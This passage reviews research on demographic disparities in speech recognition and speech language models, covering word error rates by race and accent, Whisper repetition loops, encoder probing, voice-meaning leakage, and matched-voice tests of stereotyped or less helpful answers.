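In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) studied the collection of interviews that supplied the Black speakers for the 2020 audit, and attributed the high error rates to both dialect and differences in recording quality. But noise does not explain the gap in Fair-Speech. Herron and colleagues discarded from their matched comparisons every recording in which the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the background, and all three recognizers still made more errors on Black speakers. Their noise measure would miss some problems, such as echo or a muffled microphone, so equipment may still account for part of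 the difference.

There is suggestive evidence that some measured error comes from the reference transcripts. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English, one made by linguists and three by professional transcribers. Scoring one human transcript against another, as if it were a recognizer's output, gave a WER between 10% and 20%. The choice of reference transcript could also change a real recognizer's WER by about 5%.

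Two of the human transcripts came from Rev, a transcription company whose recognizer was trained on its transcribers' work. The recognizer's output resembled those two transcripts more than the others. Rev instructed transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which leaves unclear whether to write "he a pastor" as spoken or add "is". The recognizer probably learned its transcribers' habits. Heuser and colleagues did not test this directly by training the same recognizer on two sets of transcripts of the same speech.

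Research on tokens mostly compares languages, not dialects. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) found that Whisper's tokens were slightly longer in languages with more training speech. The correlation was only 0.21, so training hours accounted for about 4% of the variation in token length. Lin and colleagues conclude that more recordings can't fix a poor set of tokens. But tokens are an unlikely explanation for gaps within English, because a dialect phrase such as "he a pastor" uses the same common words as standard English. They may matter more for people who switch languages mid-sentence.

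### Pronunciation and expected wording

Some errors involve dialect grammar. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) examined more than 100 hours of African American English and found that two recognizers, DeepSpeech and Google's cloud service, made more errors around the habitual "be".

Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, tested pronunciation and wording together. They ran a version of the recognizer wav2vec 2.0 with and without an added language model. The recordings were interviews from the late 1960s with 68 speakers of African American English in Washington, DC. They looked at words in which speakers often drop a final consonant, as in "col'" for "cold", or say "-in'" for "-ing". Shortened words are easier to confuse with others. For example, "tes'" is one sound away from 21 English words, including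 "guess" and "ten".

The shortened pronunciations raised WER by 2 to 4 percentage points with and without the language model, a small effect given how much of this kind of speech the recognizer gets wrong. The language model reduced errors on these words from 12,734 to 8,283, so knowledge of likely wording can help dialect speakers considerably. However, Mojarad and Tang had trained it on transcripts of interviews from Washington, including the ones they tested. A language model trained on newspapers would have been a fairer test of whether decoders penalize dialect.

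Gaps between groups can also arise when a recognizer doesn't predict words. Saha and colleagues used voice commands to test recognizers that transcribe sounds, and found error rates for Latino speakers about 6 percentage points above the average. The 2020 audit also found a racial gap when speakers said identical phrases.

### Nine recognizers on the same recordings

Ginjala and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether decoders cause the gaps, putting about 43,000 recordings through nine recognizers. About 26,500 came from Fair-Speech and the rest from Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud and report their own accent. Wav2Vec2-large has no language model, the three Whisper models learned likely wordings only from transcripts, and the other five have text-trained decoders. If text-trained language models penalized dialect heavily, those five should have had the widest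 racial gaps.

| Recognizer | WER, Black speakers | WER, White speakers | Max/min ratio, ethnicity | Max/min ratio, accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
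| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Black speakers fared worst in every model, including Wav2Vec2-large, which has no language model, so a recognizer can have a racial gap without one. The five models with text-trained decoders had max/min ratios between 2.3 and 3.7, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that these decoders do not widen racial gaps.

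That conclusion depends on the measure. In the Whisper models, Asian speakers have the lowest error rates, not White speakers. The ratio of Black speakers' error rates to White speakers' ranges from 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper and from 1.3 to 3.7 for the newer design, so by this measure the gap looks clearly wider.

But when Veliche and colleagues ran Whisper-small on Fair-Speech in an earlier test, they got a WER of 4.5% for White speakers, compared with 10.5% in the later study. Their WER for Black speakers, 17.0%, was close to the later study's 18.6%. There is a similar discrepancy for speakers aged 46 to 65, who had the lowest error rate of any age group in the earlier test (5.1%) and one of the highest in the later one (12.8%). Inserted words account for less than one percentage point of the White speakers' error rate, so hallucination does not explain the difference. The later test may have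 cut off long recordings, since Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute.

With the earlier figures, Whisper-small's ratio between Black and White speakers would be 3.8, about the same as Qwen3-ASR-0.6B's. The newer decoders would then look no worse than Whisper, as Ginjala and colleagues say. But they also treat it as a real improvement that the gap nearly disappears in Whisper-large-v3, and this would probably be an artifact. When Veliche and colleagues tested the preceding version, large-v2, its WER was 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for White speakers.

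Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a low WER for Black speakers, 8.45%, but this was still three times its WER for White speakers, 2.79%. Canary-Qwen made more errors on both groups, but its ratio was only 2.4. The smaller version of Qwen3 had a higher ratio, 3.7. The larger version helped Black speakers far more, reducing their WER by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for White speakers.

Ginjala and colleagues also describe Fair-Speech as sentences that everyone read from the same prompts, which would rule out differences in wording. Veliche and colleagues, who collected the dataset, contradict that description. Wording may not matter much here, since Herron and colleagues found little difference between groups in the share of words missing from a standard English dictionary. But a dictionary check would miss grammatical differences such as "she be working", where each word is standard.

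### Accents and compressed audio

Among the text-trained models, Qwen3 compresses the encoder's output lightly and Granite compresses it heavily. Granite uses a Q-former, a component that condenses the encoder's vectors into far fewer. If this summary leaves out small differences between vowels, the language model can't recover them from the sound.

Ginjala and colleagues found that accent gaps tracked compression more closely than language model size. Among three models of roughly 2 billion parameters, the max/min ratio across accents was 1.8 with light compression, 2.0 with medium compression and 3.3 with heavy compression. Size had no consistent effect, since the larger Qwen3 model had a smaller accent gap than its sibling but the larger Granite model had a bigger one. Ethnicity showed the opposite pattern to accent, with a lower ratio for the heavily compressed Granite-2B than for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B.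 The researchers suggest that accents depend on finer acoustic detail, but this explanation seems convenient because the racial gaps in these recordings presumably involve accent too.

The accent result also rests on small groups. Granite-2B's best-served group, Canadians, had 99 recordings. The two largest groups, with American and Indian accents, had 1,193 and 511. The WER for Indian accents was 1.35 times that for American accents in Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 1.23 times in Canary-Qwen and 1.24 times in Granite-2B, so heavier compression did not go with a wider gap between these two groups. Compression is a plausible cause of wider gaps, but the evidence for it is weak.

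### Inserted words in Whisper

Larger versions of a model usually make fewer errors, but Whisper's WER on Indian-accented speech fell from 17.6% in the small model to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in large-v3. The rise came from inserted words, which amounted to 3.22% of the words spoken with the small model, 1.53% with the medium model and 9.62% with large-v3. Substitutions fell from 12.9% to 10.0% to 8.3%, so the largest model was the best at identifying the words people said.

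Ginjala and colleagues sorted the 495 words that large-v3 inserted on the 511 Indian-accented recordings. About 43% belonged to repetition loops, in which the decoder keeps repeating a phrase. For one sentence about a man named Boyd, the output began "the 1st day of the 1st day of". Another 48% were function words such as "the" and "of", and the remaining 9% were invented content. The same model had an insertion rate of 0.96% on American-accented recordings. None of the five models with text-trained decoders exceeded 3.07% on Indian accents.

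The 9.62% insertion rate is very uncertain, as the researchers' 95% range for the corresponding WER runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. They allowed Whisper to write up to 440 tokens per recording, so a single transcript stuck in a loop could add hundreds of words. A few such transcripts may have produced most of the increase, and another sample of Indian speakers might show a much smaller one. African-accented speech also had a raised insertion rate with large-v3, at 3.63%, but that figure comes from only 51 recordings. Someone dictating a message would probably not get a loop, and would notice it if they did.

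### Noise, silence and missing audio

Recordings made in a kitchen or on a bus are rarely as clean as those in a test collection, so Ginjala and colleagues degraded the test recordings in four ways, each at three levels of severity. They added background noise, simulated an echo, inserted silence, and blanked out parts of the audio.

Echo did little harm to the speech recognizers that include a language model. The heaviest noise, as loud as the speech, raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall WER on Fair-Speech from 4.7% to 7.4%. With 30% of the audio blanked out, its WER was 33.9% and Wav2Vec2-large's was 58.9%.

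With so much audio missing, the max/min ratio across ethnic groups fell in every model, to between 36% and 79% of its value on clean recordings. Most of this drop is arithmetic, because adding the same number of errors to every group lowers the ratio even though the gap between groups stays the same. Suppose a recognizer gets 3% of one group's words wrong and 9% of another's, and the damage adds 30 errors per hundred words for everyone. The rates become 33% and 39%, and the ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.2, but the recognizer is no fairer, since the second group still gets six more errors per hundred words.

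Moderate damage to the recordings sometimes widened the gaps. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest accent ratio on clean recordings, 1.8, but noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech raised it to 3.0. The WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. The decrease is presumably due to chance, since noise doesn't make speech easier to recognize. The increase for Indian accents suggests that testing in quiet conditions can underestimate how often a product fails these speakers in daily use.

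Inserting silence into recordings produced the strangest results. When the silence equaled a quarter of a recording's length, Whisper-small's WER for African accents rose to about four times its clean value, and the accent ratio rose from 3.2 to 15.0. With two or three times as much silence, the ratio nearly returned to normal. In Whisper-large-v3, the most severe level of silence lowered the WER for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% but raised it for English accents from 7.7% to 30.4%. If an Indian accent reliably triggered loops, more silence should not have stopped them. It seems more likely that speech unlike the training data makes Whisper more prone to loops, and that small details of the recording determine when one starts.

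The decoder is the most likely source of these loops. When 30% of the audio was missing, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words on Fair-Speech, 86% of them repetitions. Wav2Vec2-large, which has no decoder of this kind, produced almost no repetitions. But a text-trained language model doesn't always prevent them. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted only 1,353 words, 3% of them repetitions, whereas about half of the two Granite models' insertions were repetitions. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to Granite's heavy compression. This is somewhat better evidence for an effect of compression than the accent ratios, because it doesn't depend on 99 Canadians, though the models still differ in other ways.

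### Group differences inside the encoder

If recognizers without a language model have gaps too, the encoder is an obvious place to look. An encoder is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the vectors from the layer below. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) used layer-wise probing to find the layer at which the groups begin to differ. They froze the encoder and, for every layer, trained a very simple recognizer, called a probe, to turn that layer's vectors into text. A probe with a single linear layer can do little processing of its own, so if it makes more errors on children's speech, the encoder layer's vectors probably represent that speech less clearly.

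The researchers tested seven self-supervised speech models, including versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and the encoder of Whisper-medium. The recordings came from Fair-Speech and from a collection of voice commands by 1,038 speakers that the speaker company Sonos released. For each layer, they calculated how far the groups' error rates lay from the overall rate on average:

bias = (1/k) × Σ |WER of group − overall WER|

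The sum runs over all *k* groups. If the overall rate is 20% and the two groups have rates of 16% and 24%, the bias is 4 percentage points.

Differences between groups appeared in the first layer. They generally grew in higher layers as overall recognition improved, and were close to their largest in the layers that were best for recognition. Non-native speakers and children fared worst, while men and women differed little. Part of the growth probably occurred because hardly anyone's words can be recovered from the lowest layers, which leaves little room for groups to differ. But that can't explain why the differences were still near their peak in the most accurate layers.

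More surprisingly, a model trained only on French showed the same disadvantage for non-native speakers of English as the models trained on English. So did a model trained on 53 languages. The simplest version of the training-speech explanation, that an encoder favors the accents most common in its training data, doesn't account for this. Some speech may be harder to represent whatever the training data. Or the probes may have learned the bias themselves, because they were trained on English recordings mostly of native speakers.

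Further training for speech recognition improved accuracy but barely changed the differences between groups, even with a method designed to make the model fairer. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues infer that the bias enters during the original training on audio without transcripts. If they are right, a developer who adapts an already trained encoder for dictation inherits a bias that adaptation alone may not remove.

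### Shifted or scattered sounds

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) examines what form this unfairness takes. A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the vowel in "bet". The encoder converts each spoken example of a phoneme into a vector, which can be pictured as a point in space. Points for the same phoneme should lie close together and away from those for other phonemes.

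Recognition can fail for a group of speakers in two ways. The group's points for a phoneme may form a tight cluster in a different place from other speakers' points, which the paper calls systematic error. A recognizer trained mostly on other speakers will misread them, but more training speech from the group should teach it the new location. The points may instead be centered in the right place but so widely scattered that some land among the points of another phoneme. The paper calls this random error, and it is harder to fix because no boundary between the two phonemes would classify all the points correctly.

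The researchers tested for shifted clusters by training simple phoneme classifiers on speakers from only one group and comparing them with classifiers trained on an equal number of speakers from a mixture of groups. If a group's sounds were merely shifted, a classifier trained only on that group should work much better for it. Single-group training helped Latino, Asian and native speakers slightly, mainly in the lower layers. Training only on children did not improve results for any group, including children. In the layers that represented phonemes well, the same groups did best regardless of which group the classifier was trained on.

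Scatter matched the pattern of errors better. The researchers took 30 examples of each phoneme from each speaker and measured the distance from every point to its three nearest neighbors of the same phoneme. Distances were larger for children than for adults and larger for African American than for White speakers. By the final layers, distances for most phonemes were also larger for Latino and Asian speakers than for native speakers. In every model, the classifiers made more errors on the phonemes with more scatter.

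The gaps in phoneme classification were modest, at 2% to 4% between African American and White speakers and 4% to 8% between dialect groups. Only 98 people in the Sonos collection reported their ethnicity, so the racial result is less certain than the one for children. The software that marked where each phoneme begins and ends may also have been less accurate for some groups, which would scatter their points for reasons unrelated to the encoder. It is also unclear whether the encoder represents these voices imprecisely or the speakers vary their pronunciation more, which is quite plausible for children.

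### From open models to products

None of these experiments completely isolates a cause. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of training data and design, because their nine recognizers differ in both. Common Voice's sentences come from Wikipedia, which is also standard training text for language models, so some decoders may have been trained on the exact sentences. A cleaner experiment would train one recognizer several times and change only the speakers, the transcripts or the decoder. That is expensive for a large model, and outsiders rarely have the training data.

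The recordings are also easier than much everyday speech, and people reading Wikipedia sentences aloud can't choose their own grammar. A decoder that favors standard wording would do the most harm in casual conversation, where people use more dialect. The finding that text-trained decoders don't widen racial gaps may therefore not hold for captions of a family video call.

The models tested also differ from the products people use. The probing studies used encoders with roughly 100 to 300 million parameters, far smaller than the best current recognizers, and companies add their own settings and checks. For example, OpenAI's Whisper software retries with some randomness when its output is too repetitive. Ginjala and colleagues excluded randomness to make their results reproducible, so an app that uses OpenAI's software as supplied may produce fewer repetitive loops than their figures suggest.

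## Tests that change only the speaker's voice

A speech language model can recognize every word correctly and still give one speaker a worse answer than another. Word error rate (WER) doesn't capture this difference because it measures only transcription errors. Researchers can detect it with a matched-voice test, in which they present the same text in different voices and compare the responses. If a model suggests yoga to a woman and martial arts to a man who said the same sentence, the wording can't be the reason. Sociolinguists have long run similar experiments, called "matched guise" experiments, on human listeners.

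A model can respond differently to the same recording on two occasions, so researchers have to measure how much its responses vary when the voice stays the same. Responses to two voices may also differ because the model misheard one of the speakers, which transcript audits already measure. To show unequal treatment beyond mishearing, a study needs evidence that the model understood both voices equally well.

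### Scores for interviews and English tests

According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some companies use AI to transcribe interview answers and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use it for oral reading tests. An unfair score can therefore keep someone from getting a job or lower a student's grade.

*The Cost of Sounding Different* (Ahia et al., 2026) tested how Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-Audio 1.5 and Qwen 3 Omni score interviews, presentations and English tests in five accents. The models gave some accents lower scores for identical content. They also labeled some speech hard to understand even though they transcribed it accurately. The study included a check with 52 human speakers.

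That last result rules out the simplest defense of the scores, that the models missed some of the words. It is weaker evidence of how hard a person would find the speech to understand, because a model trained on a vast number of voices may follow accents that an examiner can't. There may also be good reason to score pronunciation in an English test. But an accent should not lower the score for what a candidate said in an interview, and an employer who reads "hard to understand" in a report will probably take it as a fact about the candidate.

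A matched-voice test can't show whether a model reacts to the sound of an accent or to the group it associates with that sound. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues separated the two by pairing identical native speech with pictures of different people. In English, most of the closed models (those whose developers don't release them for download) reported a non-native accent when the face was Asian. Because the speech was native, the models must have inferred the accent from the face. This error can't occur on a phone call, where there is no picture, but it shows that a model's judgment of an accent can depend on something other than sound.

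### Accent and the accuracy of answers

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) built a larger and more systematic test called TRIAD. They wrote 120 emotionally neutral sentences about everyday subjects and defined 24 synthetic voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash speech synthesizer spoke every sentence in every voice and in ten styles, such as cheerful, bored and whispered, producing 28,800 recordings in which accent, wording and style varied independently.

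The researchers played recordings in four of the styles to two commercial models for live conversation, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. For each recording, the model answered a comprehension question about the sentence, and software checked the answer against the expected wording. Each model completed 11,520 trials.

| Accent of the synthetic voice | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
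|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Gap, highest to lowest | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |

A gap of 5.7 points means about one extra wrong answer a day for someone who asks twenty questions. The gaps between age bands were smaller: 3.2 points for gpt-realtime-2 and 2.5 for Gemini. When the researchers randomly reassigned the voices to accent groups, gaps as large as the real ones appeared less than once in a thousand attempts.

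These accuracy figures don't separate speech recognition errors from unequal treatment. A model that mistakes "Tuesday" for "Thursday" will answer wrongly even if it treats all speakers equally. The researchers screened the recordings with a speech recognizer and re-recorded the 3.1% in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong, so at least one recognizer could transcribe nearly all the speech correctly. But the conversational models may recognize speech less accurately than that recognizer.

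A second measure compared the responses themselves. Changing the voice altered gpt-realtime-2's responses 23% as much as changing the sentence did, and Gemini's 19% as much, after subtracting the variation that occurs when the voice stays the same. The measure covers the pitch, loudness and speed of the spoken reply as well as its wording, so it would also rise if a model merely replied more slowly to an older voice. The results show that the voice affects the responses, but not that anyone got a worse answer.

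TRIAD's main limit is that one synthesizer, Gemini, made all the voices. If its Mandarin-accented English is less clear than a real speaker's, the synthesizer caused part of the gap. The cause can't just be that Google's model reacts oddly to Google's synthetic voices, because OpenAI's model had the wider gap. But both models were tested on the same recordings, so a badly rendered accent would have made both perform worse.

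Shamsaie and Modarressi compared their synthetic test with 60 hours of real conversation. Ten open encoders ranked almost the same on both (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the gaps between groups in the synthetic speech predicted those in the real speech fairly well (0.86). This is good evidence that the synthetic voices resemble real ones in ways that affect encoders. A much weaker check used a classifier that learned age from the synthetic voices. It placed 83% of real speakers within one age band of the right one, but with only three bands, always guessing "middle-aged" would score 100%. All these checks concern open encoders, so the 5.7 and 4.8 points for the two commercial models still come from synthetic speech alone.

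### How voice and meaning overlap in an encoder

The paper also offers a theory of why such gaps arise. Some directions in an encoder's vector space correspond to changes in what someone says, and others to changes in who says it. If the two sets of directions were at right angles, a component that used only the meaning directions would get the same input on average from every group of speakers. If they overlap, switching from an American to an Indian voice also moves the vector slightly along the meaning directions.

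Shamsaie and Modarressi call this overlap leakage and write it as Λ. It is 0 when the voice and meaning directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. They then prove that leakage puts a floor under the average difference between groups:

average of D² ≥ ρ² × (δ² / m) × Λ

D is the difference between two groups' average results when a simple linear component is applied to the vectors. The distance between the groups' average vectors is δ, the number of directions in each set is m (eight in this study), and ρ² is the share of the component's sensitivity that falls on the meaning directions. The proof starts from the shift between two groups, which has length δ and lies entirely in the voice directions. The squared projection of that shift onto a randomly chosen meaning direction averages δ²Λ/m. The component's sensitivity to other directions can only add to the average.

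WavLM, for example, had a leakage of 0.29. If δ is 1 and the component reads only meaning, the floor for D² is 0.29/8, or about 0.036, which makes a typical D about 0.19. Reducing the leakage to 0.08 would lower a typical D to 0.10. Because D is squared in the formula, the difference between groups shrinks proportionally less than the leakage does.

The inequality holds for an average over randomly chosen components and randomly chosen shifts between groups, so it does not guarantee a floor for any one product. A developer could still find a component that extracts meaning well and does not respond to the direction in which two particular groups differ. A companion result covers the worst case, but it assumes that the groups differ in exactly the direction where voice and meaning overlap most. Also, D measures a difference in average output, which need not produce additional errors.

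Across the ten encoders, leakage correlated strongly with the measured size of D (0.93), but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the formula predicts the same relationship for random components. It is more useful to compare leakage with the accent gap, which measures how much more clearly an encoder separates the 120 sentences for one accent than for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. WavLM had the lowest leakage and the smallest accent gap (0.041), while Parakeet, a speech recognition model, had the highest leakage (0.56) and the largest gap (0.091). All ten encoders did best on General American.

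Leakage may not cause the accent gap, however. The four encoders from recognizers and speech language models, including Whisper's, had more leakage and wider gaps than the four self-supervised encoders. But the two groups differ in many other ways, such as their training data, and any of these differences could cause both the higher leakage and the wider gaps.

### Reducing the overlap with an adapter

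If leakage causes gaps, reducing it should narrow them. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested this with ORCA, an adapter of 1.9 million parameters that processes an encoder's vectors without changing the encoder. The adapter learns to group recordings by text, by voice and by style, and training penalizes overlap between the directions it uses for each. Every training batch represents the 24 voices equally.

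On WavLM, ORCA cut leakage from 0.29 to 0.08 and the accent gap from 0.041 to 0.019. On Whisper's encoder, which started with a leakage of 0.51 and an accent gap of 0.089, it lowered leakage to 0.11 and shrank the gap by about two-thirds, to 0.031. The adapter did not change the path from Whisper's encoder to its decoder, so Whisper's own transcripts stayed the same. The improvement would help other tools that take their input from the adapter, but not someone using Whisper for dictation.

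The researchers also tested the repaired WavLM on real speech, using a simple recognizer and a collection of international English accents. WER fell for every accent, from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served group and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served. An attraction of the method is that it narrowed the error gap, from 12.6 to 8.6 points, without making recognition worse for any group. But ORCA's training data included balanced portions of the labeled collections that the study used for its real-speech tests, so the adapter may have benefited from training on those collections.

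Removing parts of ORCA shows that leakage is only one of the causes. Without the overlap penalty, the error gap on real speech still fell to 10.4 points, more than half of the full improvement. Without equal representation of the voices, leakage was almost as low as in the complete version (0.10), but the accent gap was 0.029 instead of 0.019. If leakage alone determined the accent gap, it would have been nearly the same in both versions. Ordinary balancing of the training data seems to account for much of the improvement.

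### Less help, but no less politeness

Accuracy suits comprehension questions, but many people ask chatbots for advice, where no single answer is right. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) studied such requests by cloning twelve voices, a man's and a woman's for each of six English accents. Each voice asked 40 questions, once fluently and once with hesitations. Three speech language models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) gave 2,880 answers in all. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the text of the answers without knowing who had asked.

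The results depended heavily on how the judge evaluated the answers. When it rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, accent had no significant effect on helpfulness or any other quality, though most ratings clustered at 3, which could easily hide small differences. When it compared two answers to the same question, answers to the Eastern European voices did worst, winning 142 comparisons and losing 192. When it chose the best and worst of six answers, the differences were again not significant.

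Eighteen people then chose the most and least helpful of four answers at a time. They rated the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American voices, and they rated the answers to Indian voices highest. The human judges may be more sensitive than the AI judge, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude. A developer who relies on an AI judge to rate answers one by one could miss a difference that users would notice.

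The models were almost equally polite to everyone, and the judge saw no difference in respectfulness in 88% of the paired comparisons. The disadvantage was vague advice. Answers rated 1 or 2 for helpfulness had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those rated 4 or 5, and most of the low-rated answers suggested nothing specific the user could do. A user who got a short, polite answer would have trouble noticing this bias without seeing the longer answer someone else got.

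Mishearing probably doesn't explain the difference for OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, which transcribed the Eastern European voices with a WER of 5.8%, lower than for any other accent. The explanation is less clear for LFM2-Audio. Its widest difference in helpfulness, 0.59 points, was between Southern British and Eastern European voices, and its WER was 15.1% for the Southern British voices and 57.4% for the Eastern European ones. Some of those errors occurred because the model answered the question instead of transcribing it, so they don't prove that it misheard, but they make it a poor example of a model that understood everyone equally.

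Model quality seems to matter more than accent. Of 879 answers with low ratings, only four came from Qwen3-Omni, the largest of the three models. Its range across accents was also much smaller, at 0.14 points.

The study's most striking result is that women with Eastern European accents got the least helpful answers, with an average rating of 3.15, compared with 3.62 for Southern British women. This is also its least secure result, because each combination of accent and gender had only one voice. The 3.15 average comes from a clone of one woman's voice, and something peculiar to her voice or to the cloning could have produced the difference.

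### Stereotyped suggestions

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real speakers rather than synthetic voices. To compare men and women, it used recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 neutral sentences in six emotions. To compare accents, it used recordings of 406 people with six first languages, all reading the same paragraph in English. Twelve speech language models, mostly small ones, responded to these recordings in five open-ended tasks: suggesting hobbies for the speaker, writing a short story, profiling the speaker as a luxury shopper, assessing an actor's prospects and reviewing a job candidate.

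Another language model extracted the relevant details from each response, such as the hobby or the occupation, and a human checker agreed with 97% of its extractions. The researchers compared how often each detail appeared for each group. Their score for men and women is the percentage of one group's details that would have to change to match the other group's distribution. A score of 0 means both groups got the same mix of details, and 100 means they had no details in common.

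| Task | Average score, gender | Average score, accent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Assessing an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The model DeSTA had the highest score, 46, when suggesting hobbies to men and women. It suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking, martial arts and musical instruments more often to men. Its stories included more nurses, waitresses and librarians when the voice was female, and more mechanics and jazz musicians when it was male. Lin, Hirota and colleagues describe a score of 46 as distributions that barely overlap, but by their own formula, the distributions for men and women overlapped by more than half. The difference is still large, given that the men and women said exactly the same things.

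The evidence is much stronger for gender bias than for accent bias, although the two columns of the table look similar. Of the 60 combinations of model and task, 53 showed a significant difference by gender and only 19 by accent. Each speaker in the accent comparison contributed one recording, so chance could produce large scores. For example, an accent score of 16.4 for one of Google's Gemma models when suggesting hobbies was not significant, but a gender score of 2.5 for a Qwen model was. The models ranked similarly for accent bias (a correlation of 0.76) in a second collection, in which 24 speakers read many more sentences, so the accent results are not just noise.

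The low scores for reviewing job candidates don't necessarily contradict what Ahia and colleagues found for interviews, because the tests differed. The models in *VIBE* were given a neutral sentence or a standard reading passage and told to treat it as a candidate's response. With nothing to assess, most of them gave everyone middling competence and average pay. Lin, Hirota and colleagues warn that a model can get a low score by ignoring the speaker. A real interview answer gives a model more to judge, and a numerical score leaves more room for small deductions than a choice between "entry-level" and "standard" pay.

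*VIBE* uses a strict definition of bias that counts any systematic difference. Suggesting different hobbies to different speakers does not deprive anyone of a correct answer, and some users may want a chatbot to adapt to them. The harm is mainly representational and is clearest in the stories, where the user asked for an imaginary person and got a waitress or a mechanic depending on the voice.

### Multiple-choice questions

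*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. The researchers turned a multiple-choice knowledge test into speech in English, Chinese and Korean, with a male and a female synthetic voice and two or three accents per language. They also presented the answer options in the original and the reverse order. The nine models tested were fairly stable across accents and genders but sensitive to language and to the order of the options.

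For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 82% of questions spoken in an American accent, 81% in a British accent and 80% in an Indian accent when the English voice was male and the answer options were in their original order. With the female voice, accuracy was slightly lower for the American accent than for the other two. Reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.75 percentage points in every language, accent and voice.

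This result conflicts with TRIAD's less than it seems to. The English part of the test has no Spanish or Mandarin accent, the accents for which TRIAD found the widest gaps. The only comparison the studies share is between American and Indian accents, where TRIAD found gaps of 2.6 and 2.1 points. Wei and colleagues had 400 questions per setting, so few that chance can easily shift an accuracy of 80% by two points, and their test could miss a gap as large as TRIAD's.

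Multiple choice also hides some kinds of unequal treatment. A model that must pick A, B, C or D can't give one speaker a vaguer answer than another. The options may also help a model that misheard the question, since four answers about chemistry make the topic fairly clear. TRIAD's questions didn't provide this help. Sensitivity to the order of the options is largely a weakness of the format, because people who talk to an assistant don't read out four answers to choose from.

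Even with this format, some models react strongly to an accent. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) is a spoken test of social stereotypes. Some of its questions give enough information for an answer, and others don't, so the right response is that one can't tell. Switching between American and British voices changed Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by no more than about three points in categories such as age, disability and nationality. LLaMA-Omni was also mostly stable, except on questions that combined race with social class. When the information was sufficient, it got 39% right with American voices and 63% with British ones. When it was insufficient, the figures were 99.7% and 84%. The model apparently gave a definite answer more often when the voice was British.

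### Synthetic, cloned and human voices

Studies can also disagree because the accents in their recordings differ in strength. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, voice cloning may have weakened the accents. When asked to name the accent, the three models labeled 171 of 180 recordings as mainstream American English. The models may be bad at naming accents, but Whisper usually transcribes some accents less accurately than others, and a small version of it transcribed all six about equally well, with word error rates between 10.8% and 11.5%.

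A check on sound quality also suggests that the cloned accents were mild. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used UTMOS, software that predicts how natural listeners would find a voice, and found no significant differences between accents. They took this as a sign that the cloning worked equally well for all of them. But accents themselves affect UTMOS scores. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) applied UTMOS to real speech from Japanese speakers of English and found that less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores. Strong cloned accents should therefore have lowered the scores too. If the accents were mild, the cloning study probably underestimates how differently the models would treat people with strong ones.

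TRIAD may have a similar problem, because its screening replaced recordings that a recognizer transcribed poorly, and some of these may have had the strongest accents. However, human checkers generally agreed about the speakers' gender, age band and accent in a sample of the recordings. Wei and colleagues instructed two stock Gemini voices to speak in different accents, so each English accent is one synthesizer's imitation.

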